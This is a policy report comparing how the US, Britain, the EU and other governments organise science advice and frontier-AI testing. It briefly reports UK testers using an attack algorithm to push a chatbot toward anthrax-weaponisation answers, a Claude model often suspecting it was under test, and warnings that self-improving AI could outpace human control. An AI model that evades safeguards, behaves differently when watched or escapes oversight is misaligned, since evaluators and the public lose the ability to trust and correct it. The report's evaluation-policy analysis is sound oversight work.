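A definition can decide who has to obey a law. If Congress or an agency later wrote rules for "super intelligence", a broad definition could include a hospital's scheduling software, and a narrow one could leave out a small model that is dangerous only in biology. OSTP is well suited to defining such terms, which takes a general understanding of the technology and a lot of discussion with lawyers.

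### Has the office taken over the testing center?

Evidence for the most important change for OSTP comes largely from anonymous sources. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from the news site The Information. A senior Commerce Department official had told The Information that about six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the center. A White House official said that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment.

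If the timing is right, the invitation came around April, when the administration hired a director for the center and pushed him out within days. Lutnick may simply have wanted help with a troubled unit. The White House official attributed the later move to coordination problems with Commerce, saying they showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

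One public document, a letter from Senator Ted Budd, weakly supports this account. Budd asked for the center to resume publishing, and he wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross rather than to Lutnick, whose department includes the center. He may have known that they were helping to run it, or he may have chosen them because the June order gave both a role in frontier AI.

In November, two anonymous former officials described to the Associated Press informal reporting to a White House office. That reporting may be part of the same plan. The Associated Press did not name the office. OSTP is a reasonable guess given the October story, but the National Cyber Director's office fits equally well, and the chief of staff's might too.

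It is still unknown whether the three officials moved. An informal reporting arrangement in November seems to fall short of the transfer described in October, so the plan may have stalled or become less formal. The officials may also have moved without any announcement, as staff on loan to the White House often do.

The center is still part of the Commerce Department, and the June order gives OSTP no authority over it. The head of NIST was still the center's acting director in November.

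If Kratsios does co-manage the center, he has had some responsibility for its decisions since the spring. These would include the pause in publishing that officials reportedly ordered in June, two months after Lutnick's invitation. OSTP would also have gained a way to get tests done, which it has never had before. Moving three senior people would be a serious loss for the center, though. It may have only about 23 staff, so it would lose roughly one in eight, probably including some of the most experienced.

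### Who coordinates now?

The people in charge changed again within weeks. Wiles had directed the departments working on AI policy for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. On November 6 Trump named Stephen Miller to succeed her as chief of staff (White House, 2026).

Cairncross left two weeks later. Miller had reportedly pushed for his removal, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). The White House first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. By November 23 the plan had changed, and Clayton was to do the job until the Senate confirmed Davies (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes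 at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described the result as a leadership vacuum at a time of growing threats from AI.

Clayton therefore oversees the intelligence agencies, leads the president's work on AI and runs the cyber office, at least for now. If anyone has replaced Wiles as coordinator, it is most likely Clayton, though Miller has the stronger position if he wants to use it. Nobody has said who now fills Cairncross's half of the reported arrangement at the testing center.

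This concentration affects how the June order works. Trump required the NSA director to consult the National Cyber Director before setting the threshold for covered models. For now that is Clayton, who as director of national intelligence already oversees the NSA's intelligence work, so the NSA director gets less of an outside opinion. Kratsios is now the only person the NSA director must consult who doesn't lead or work for a security agency.

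Kratsios has also lasted longer than most of his colleagues. Since he took over OSTP in March 2025, the administration has changed its chief of staff, its cyber director and, more than once, the head of the testing center. He could gain influence if he remembers what earlier tests found, particularly with people who are new to the subject. But he has to know the details, and his staff turns over quickly too.

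### The cryptography findings of December

One case shows how the government handles an AI discovery that few people can check. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They told the government before the public and kept the methods and the names of the affected algorithms secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

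An adviser could not take the two companies' claims on trust, because both have an interest in showing how capable their models are and in reassuring customers. Someone had to work through the mathematics, identify which systems used the weak algorithms, and estimate how long an attacker would take to find the same flaws.

The NSA was the natural choice because it employs many mathematicians and sets cryptographic requirements for the most sensitive government networks. On December 2, three days before the announcement, it urged the operators of those networks to immediately speed up their move to the newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. It agreed that there was no immediate threat. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026)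 reports both responses.

The publicly known handling of the discovery looks fairly good. The companies warned the government first, the NSA acted before the news came out, and a foreign agency with its own experts supported the main claim. It isn't clear whether OSTP took part. The discovery is very recent, and officials would have discussed it in secret, so the lack of public mention of OSTP proves little either way.

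OSTP's own staff could not have checked the mathematics, but they could have helped advise the president on replacing the cryptography. Hospitals, banks and small towns use the same cryptography as the military and will need much longer to replace it. The president needs to know how long they will take, what it will cost and which ones need help first. The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that few people know about. A science adviser does not have that interest and can argue for fixing the flaw everywhere.

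The discovery also exposes a gap in the June order. The benchmarks measure hacking, but a model could find a new weakness in a widely used algorithm without being especially good at breaking into a network. Because the companies found the weaknesses during their own testing, the government learned of them through a phone call or a meeting rather than a review timed to a release. That worked because two companies chose to cooperate, which a developer abroad or one short of money might not do.

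### Should the testers work closer to the president?

Supporters of a closer link between the testing center and the White House argue that it would get urgent findings there faster. Suppose the government gets a model for 30 days, and on day 22 the testers find that it can take over a hospital's network. The result has to go to the acting director, who also runs the rest of NIST, then to the commerce secretary, and then to the White House, where several people may want to discuss it before the president does. A tester who worked in Kratsios's office could tell him the same day.

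They also hope the move would bring the center money and attention. George Keyworth did this for basic research at OSTP, using his access to Ronald Reagan to win large funding increases. The center could benefit from a similar advocate. Commerce has not protected it especially well, and the center has lost two directors in four months.

The argument about money is the weaker of the two. Before the reported move, the administration had already asked Congress to more than double the center's budget, and Congress had not acted. Members who doubt the center's independence may become less willing to fund it.

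The critics quoted by the Associated Press worry about political influence on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to carry out policy for the public. These worries are about what could happen, whether or not the White House has already changed a result.

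I think the critics are right, though they overstate how independent the center was. Lutnick could always overrule it, and he wants to sell American AI abroad. Moving its leaders from his supervision to Kratsios's replaces one political boss with another. Kratsios may be the better boss, since he knows the subject and has asked for more money for evaluations.

But he also helps make the policy that the tests might contradict. He told Congress in January that people paid too much attention to evaluating a handful of frontier models, and he has warned against regulating unproven harms. If the center found strong evidence of such a harm, he could keep it quiet without falsifying anything, by asking for more tests or reassigning the testers. He might sincerely believe that he was being careful.

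Co-managing the center would also weaken OSTP's ability to check the center's work. When John Marburger's staff reviewed the Energy Department's case for storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, they had not helped prepare it. If Kratsios supervises a test and then advises the president on how far to trust it, the president loses a second opinion. That might be acceptable in a small government with few experts, but the US president could have both the test and a separate review.

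The White House can get results quickly without managing the people who produce them, so the need for speed does not justify any of this. The center could send each important finding in writing to Kratsios, the National Cyber Director and the commerce secretary at the same time. Any of them could go to the president that day, and none could change the finding without the others noticing. One person from the center could also spend a few months at OSTP explaining results, while the people in charge of the tests stayed at the center.

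It would help to know which White House office the testers report to. If they report to OSTP, journalists could eventually get some of its instructions through public records requests. But if they take instructions from Kratsios as an assistant to the president, the public may never find out what he asked them to do.

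## How do other governments organize science advice and AI testing?

Britain's AI testers already have the direct access to the head of government that some people want for CAISI, NIST's AI testing center. On November 29, 2026, UK AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI that might soon improve itself without human help. He asked them to publish the letter the next day and quoted it to a parliamentary committee. The government's chief scientific adviser works in a different organization and does not run the tests.

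Other governments also separate the people who advise the leader on science from the people who test AI models. OSTP's counterparts are therefore the advisory offices, and CAISI's are the testing bodies.

### Britain's chief scientific adviser

Britain has had a government chief scientific adviser since 1964. Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist, took the job in 2023 and has served three prime ministers from two parties. She is a civil servant, so she did not have to leave when the government changed, whereas OSTP directors normally leave when a new president takes office. Kratsios helped write the Trump administration's AI policy, so he has more reason to defend it than McLean has to defend Britain's.

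McLean leads the Government Office for Science, which advises the prime minister and the Cabinet. The office calls itself operationally independent, but administratively it is part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade rather than the prime minister's office. This puts it a little further from the prime minister than OSTP is from the president.

Most departments have their own chief scientific adviser, and McLean's office coordinates them. If testers found that a new model could break into a hospital's network, the health department's adviser could find out how many hospitals had the same weakness, and another department's adviser could do the same for power stations.

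McLean also co-chairs the Council for Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts that advises the prime minister much as PCAST advises the president. In a crisis, her office convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gives scientific advice to COBR, the government's emergency committee.

The office's size is hard to compare with OSTP's. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's spending memorandum for 2026–27 (DSIT (2026)) lists the office's funding in the same line as that of the national academies, the space agency and several other bodies, and gives no separate figure.

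The chief scientific adviser heads the profession of scientists and engineers across the civil service, a duty that OSTP's director does not have. A 2026 government announcement, *New strategy sets out future of science and engineering capability across government*, describes plans to develop and keep their skills. In her 2024 update to the *Government Science Capability Review*, McLean concluded that the review had strengthened science in government since 2019, though she leads the network she was judging.

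### Britain's AI testers

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, four months before Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name of the American center, now called CAISI. UK AISI is part of a government department and no statute establishes it, so a hostile minister could damage it about as easily as a hostile commerce secretary could damage CAISI.

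UK AISI is much bigger than CAISSI. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) counted more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI, while CAISSI's budget would support only about 23 staff of all kinds. By the end of March 2026, UK AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. Those agreements are voluntary, as they are in the United States.

The AI Security Institute says its research leaders have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax as a weapon. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm they had written for the purpose. Such testing requires people who can write attack software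 and people who know enough about anthrax to recognize a correct answer.

Britain pays these specialists well by civil service standards. In the AI Security Institute's summer 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, most salaries are between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000). At the top level, the ordinary civil service salary is £74,605, and a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles it. An employer pension contribution of almost 29 percent of the ordinary salary brings the total to about $224,000.

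That is close to the roughly $200,000 that OSTP expects to spend on pay and benefits for each post, so OSTP could match it for one or two specialists without asking Congress for much money. However, salaries are generally higher in Washington than in London, and AI companies in both countries pay far more. The allowance is still a useful idea because it lets managers pay more for scarce skills without raising everybody's salary.

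UK AISI's staff also get early access to several frontier models and priority access to government computing programs, which the institute says are worth more than £1.5 billion. Researchers who want to study the newest models can't easily get all of this at a university, and some will accept lower pay for it.

UK AISI publishes much of its work, including uncomfortable results such as its finding that a Claude model often suspected it was in a test. It has released Inspect, its evaluation software, for anyone to use or examine. It has also published a study in *Science* on how chatbots change political opinions, using experiments with about 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

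UK AISI's repeated tests of hacking ability may be more useful to ministers. It found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones through most of 2025, but that recent ones were only 4 to 7 months behind. It could see the gap shrinking only because it had kept testing over time, which is difficult for an office like OSTP whose AI staff leave every year or two.

### Is CAISSI's budget really one-eighth as large?

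Official figures support the Associated Press's estimate, carried by ABC News, that CAISSI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. DSIT's (2025) research spending plans gave UK AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029–30. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times CAISSI's budget. CAISSI's budget is about one-ninth of the £66 million for 2025–26.

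The funding gap between UK AISI and CAISSI is likely to grow. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It is unclear how many years the money will cover. Spread over four years, it would raise UK AISI's budget to about £90 million a year, or 12 times CAISSI's. If Congress gave CAISSI the $27 million that the administration wants, its budget would still be less than a quarter of that amount.

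The comparison is still rough. UK AISI's £60 million probably leaves out most of the cost of the government computers it uses, but UK AISI also does more than test models. It has more than £15 million for outside research grants, and it studies how AI affects people's independence and how society can cope with AI, subjects outside CAISI's main mission. Britain probably spends several times as much as the United States on the work that both bodies do.

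### How a test result reaches the prime minister

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) describes both as full-time roles. She could explain a worrying AISI finding to the prime minister the same day and answer technical questions about it herself.

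Leung's position had the same weakness as Kratsios's reported role in managing CAISI, because she was advising on the quality of her own organization's work. UK AISI reduced this problem by publishing its methods, which lets outsiders find mistakes. Leung stepped back for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. The government said it would appoint a new AI adviser in due course.

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) reached Burnham in November without going through her. UK AISI's website identifies the signatories as the institute's directors. One of them, Henry de Zoete, had advised Rishi Sunak on AI, so he knew what a prime minister needs from such a letter.

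According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". They believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, but said they were "highly uncertain". They also warned that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems.

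This is a good example of turning technical work into advice. The directors told a politician what might happen, how sure they were, and how much he could rely on existing protections. Burnham included their uncertainty when he quoted them to the committee, but his own warning of a "dangerous tipping point" was stronger than theirs.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says UK AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. The letter probably did not cause all of this. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before it was dated, so he may have already decided to act and wanted his experts' reasons in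 writing.

The prime minister's office mentioned his conversations with UK AISI and company leaders, but not any with McLean. She may have advised him privately, but if she did not, he missed an obvious chance to get a second opinion from someone who had no part in the tests. To give a useful opinion, her office would need at least one person with recent experience evaluating frontier models, and it is not clear that it has anyone like that.

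In an emergency, the best source of advice would depend on the danger. SAGE has advised on epidemics before, so it would be the natural group to advise on a disease made with AI's help. In a cyberattack, ministers would probably turn first to the National Cyber Security Centre, which already works with UK AISI. In late November, a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, but investigators had not finished their work.

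### Criticism of the British system

Britain's experience in the Covid-19 pandemic shows that a permanent network of advisers can still fail. In early 2020 the government kept the membership and minutes of its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) secret, so other scientists could not tell what evidence ministers were hearing. It began publishing them after heavy criticism. The public inquiry concluded in its first report, in 2024, that advisers had too little freedom to disagree and that their advice often suffered from groupthink.

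Ministers could also make policy without consulting their scientific advisers. In August 2020 the government's Eat Out to Help Out program paid part of people's restaurant bills. Patrick Vallance, McLean's predecessor, told the inquiry that scientists had not seen the policy before ministers announced it. Ronald Reagan's advisers had a similar experience with missile defense, and the advisers' formal positions did not prevent it in either country.

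Groupthink is a particular danger in science advice on AI because so few people in government can test frontier models. In Britain, nearly all of them work at UK AISI. If they shared a mistaken assumption about how a model would behave outside the laboratory, the departmental advisers would struggle to notice it.

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that UK AISI keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese work on powerful AI but is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. This is difficult partly because UK AISI needs companies to keep sharing their models, and a company that expected the testers to recommend tough new rules might share less or share later. UK AISI also can't stop a company from releasing a model that fails its tests.

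Another concern is the size of the companies' gifts to the government. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for biological threats, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than three times UK AISI's planned annual budget. The lab is separate from UK AISI, and the credits could help it do valuable work. But after a gift that large, ministers may not welcome a critical report on the donors' models. Publishing UK AISI's findings on a fixed schedule, whatever they are, would help.

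### Stronger powers in the European Union

The European Union has more legal power over AI models than Britain or the United States, but less experience testing them. Its executive, the European Commission, gets general science advice from a Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. The group has up to seven members, who answer the Commission's questions and publish their opinions. A separate AI Office supervises AI models. The Commission created it in January 2024, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).

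The AI Office enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but only since August 2, 2026, has the Commission been able to investigate them, order them to fix problems and fine them, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The main steps are as follows:

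1. A company that knows it is developing one of the most advanced models must notify the Commission. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.
2. The company must assess the serious risks from the model and reduce them.
3. The Commission can demand documents and other information about how the company did this.
4. If these are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must give them access.
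5. The Commission can order changes, restrict the model or have the company withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU sets its threshold by the amount of computing, at 10²⁵ calculations, while Trump's June order uses a secret threshold based on hacking ability. A company can work out for itself whether it has passed the EU threshold, which applies whether the main danger is hacking or biology. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing. The Commission can therefore also add models below the threshold to the list.

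Models on the market before August 2, 2025, generally have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This exception matters little for frontier risk because newer models have overtaken those older ones.

The powers fill a gap that Europe noticed earlier in 2026, when Anthropic revealed how capable its Mythos model was. The EU's cybersecurity agency could get access to the model because Anthropic offered it. Asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said such access would become mandatory where necessary from August.

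Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cites a figure of 40 AI Office staff working on AI safety, out of 140. Forkast, a trade news site, reported a total of about 165 after further hiring. Many of the new posts are for lawyers and operations staff. Even if all 40 safety staff were technical, which is unlikely, the AI Office would have fewer than half as many technical people as UK AISI.

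Some outsiders doubt that this is enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a July 2026 amendment has since expanded the office's work by making it solely responsible for AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would cover, for example, a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model.

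The AI Office has more practice at checking developers' evidence than at producing its own. According to the European Commission, in the year before the office gained its new powers, it received information from companies and held technical discussions about how they assess and reduce risks. Most of the relevant developers had also signed a code of practice on how to follow the Act. This work probably taught the staff a good deal about what companies do in private, but the staff would spot weak tests more easily if they had run more tests themselves.

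FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* reports that the European Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent scientists for two years from June 2026. The panel can formally warn the AI Office that a model poses a serious risk, which can lead to an evaluation. The Act requires panel members to be independent of AI developers, so the public has more reason to trust the panel on a new model than PCAST, whose members are mostly technology executives.

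The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, is the EU's nearest equivalent to NIST's laboratories. Since 2023 it has run a center in Seville that studies the algorithms of large online platforms. The center's scientists know how to examine software from reluctant companies, but AI models that can hack pose different problems from systems that recommend videos.

UK AISI is better placed than the European Commission to judge a model when the developer cooperates, because it has the tools and has done the work many times. It can do little if a developer refuses, whereas the Commission can demand access and impose a large fine. Legal power is probably easier to acquire than testing experience. A parliament can pass a law in a year or two, but a new testing team would need at least as long to hire good people and learn from its mistakes, and it would have missed the chance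 to test earlier models before their release.

UK AISI and the European Commission could work together. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the Commission can appoint outside experts. British testers would need permission to see confidential information that companies give the Commission, and some governments might object to relying on a country outside the EU.

### Japan, Singapore, Canada and China

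Japan's prime minister chairs the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which brings together ministers and outside experts. Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. That September the institute published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an enemy would. Japan's 2025 AI law asks companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalties for those that don't.

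In Singapore, the prime minister chairs the Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council, and a foundation in the prime minister's office supports it. A center at Nanyang Technological University has served as the country's AI safety institute since 2024. Singapore has concentrated on risks that English-speaking testers may miss. In 2025 it led a joint test of two models in ten languages with other members of the international network of testing bodies. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. A small country can contribute useful results without repeating everything that UK AISI does.

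Since 2017, Canada has had a chief science adviser who advises the prime minister and the science minister. The government launched an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. That is close to the budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size of the American one. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, does part of the institute's research, and CIFAR, a nonprofit research organization, funds university scientists to do the rest. Canada has published more on how to make AI safe than on how particular frontier models perform.

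China's arrangements are the hardest to compare. A Communist Party commission created in 2023 directs science policy, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering advise the leadership. Many AI services must pass a security assessment before companies can offer them to the public, and regulators can demand information about a model's training data and algorithms.

Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. Many of the banned subjects are political, so a model that avoids criticizing the government could pass and still help somebody break into a hospital's computers.

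Some Chinese researchers study the dangers that worry Western testers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of leading models for risks including hacking, biological weapons and deception, and reported that no model had crossed its most serious thresholds. Those results are now well out of date, but outsiders can read the methods. The government also has a network of universities and institutes that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. It is less clear who would tell Xi Jinping about a dangerous result, or whether that person could speak frankly.

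### The countries side by side

The staff and budget figures below are for the testing bodies. Among the advisory offices, only OSTP has clear recent figures, with 33 paid posts and about $8 million a year.

| Country | Main science advice to the leader | Testing body | Staff | Yearly budget | Legal right to test models? | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OSTP | CAISSI | Unknown, perhaps 23 | $10 million | No, voluntary agreements | 2026 |
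| Britain | Government Office for Science | UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff; total unknown | £60 million, plus a share of £120 million | No, voluntary agreements | 2025–26 |
| European Union | Group of Chief Scientific Advisors | AI Office | About 165, including at least 40 on AI safety | Unknown | Yes, since August 2026 | 2026 |
| Japan | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | No | 2025 |
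| Singapore | Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council | AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | No | 2025 |
| Canada | Chief Science Advisor | AI Safety Institute | Unknown | C$10 million | No | 2024 |
| China | Party science commission and national academies | Regulators and several institutes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, for many public services | 2025 |

The budgets cover different things. The AI Office needs lawyers and inspectors because it enforces a law, while UK AISI gives research grants. CAISI's $10 million excludes whatever the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories spend on testing AI. The United States may have far more testing capacity than its place in the table suggests, but the public can't see most of it, and it isn't clear how much of that work reaches OSTP.

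Access is also difficult to compare because most leading developers are American. CAISI's staff can build a relationship with a company in California more easily than testers in Tokyo can, and government contracts and politics give American companies reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but a company could respond by releasing the model there later or not at all.

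Foreign testers also depend on the American government. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June. If it used them to stop a company from sharing an unreleased model abroad, UK AISI could lose access even if the company was willing to cooperate. British ministers would then have to rely on whatever CAISI or the NSA chose to tell them.
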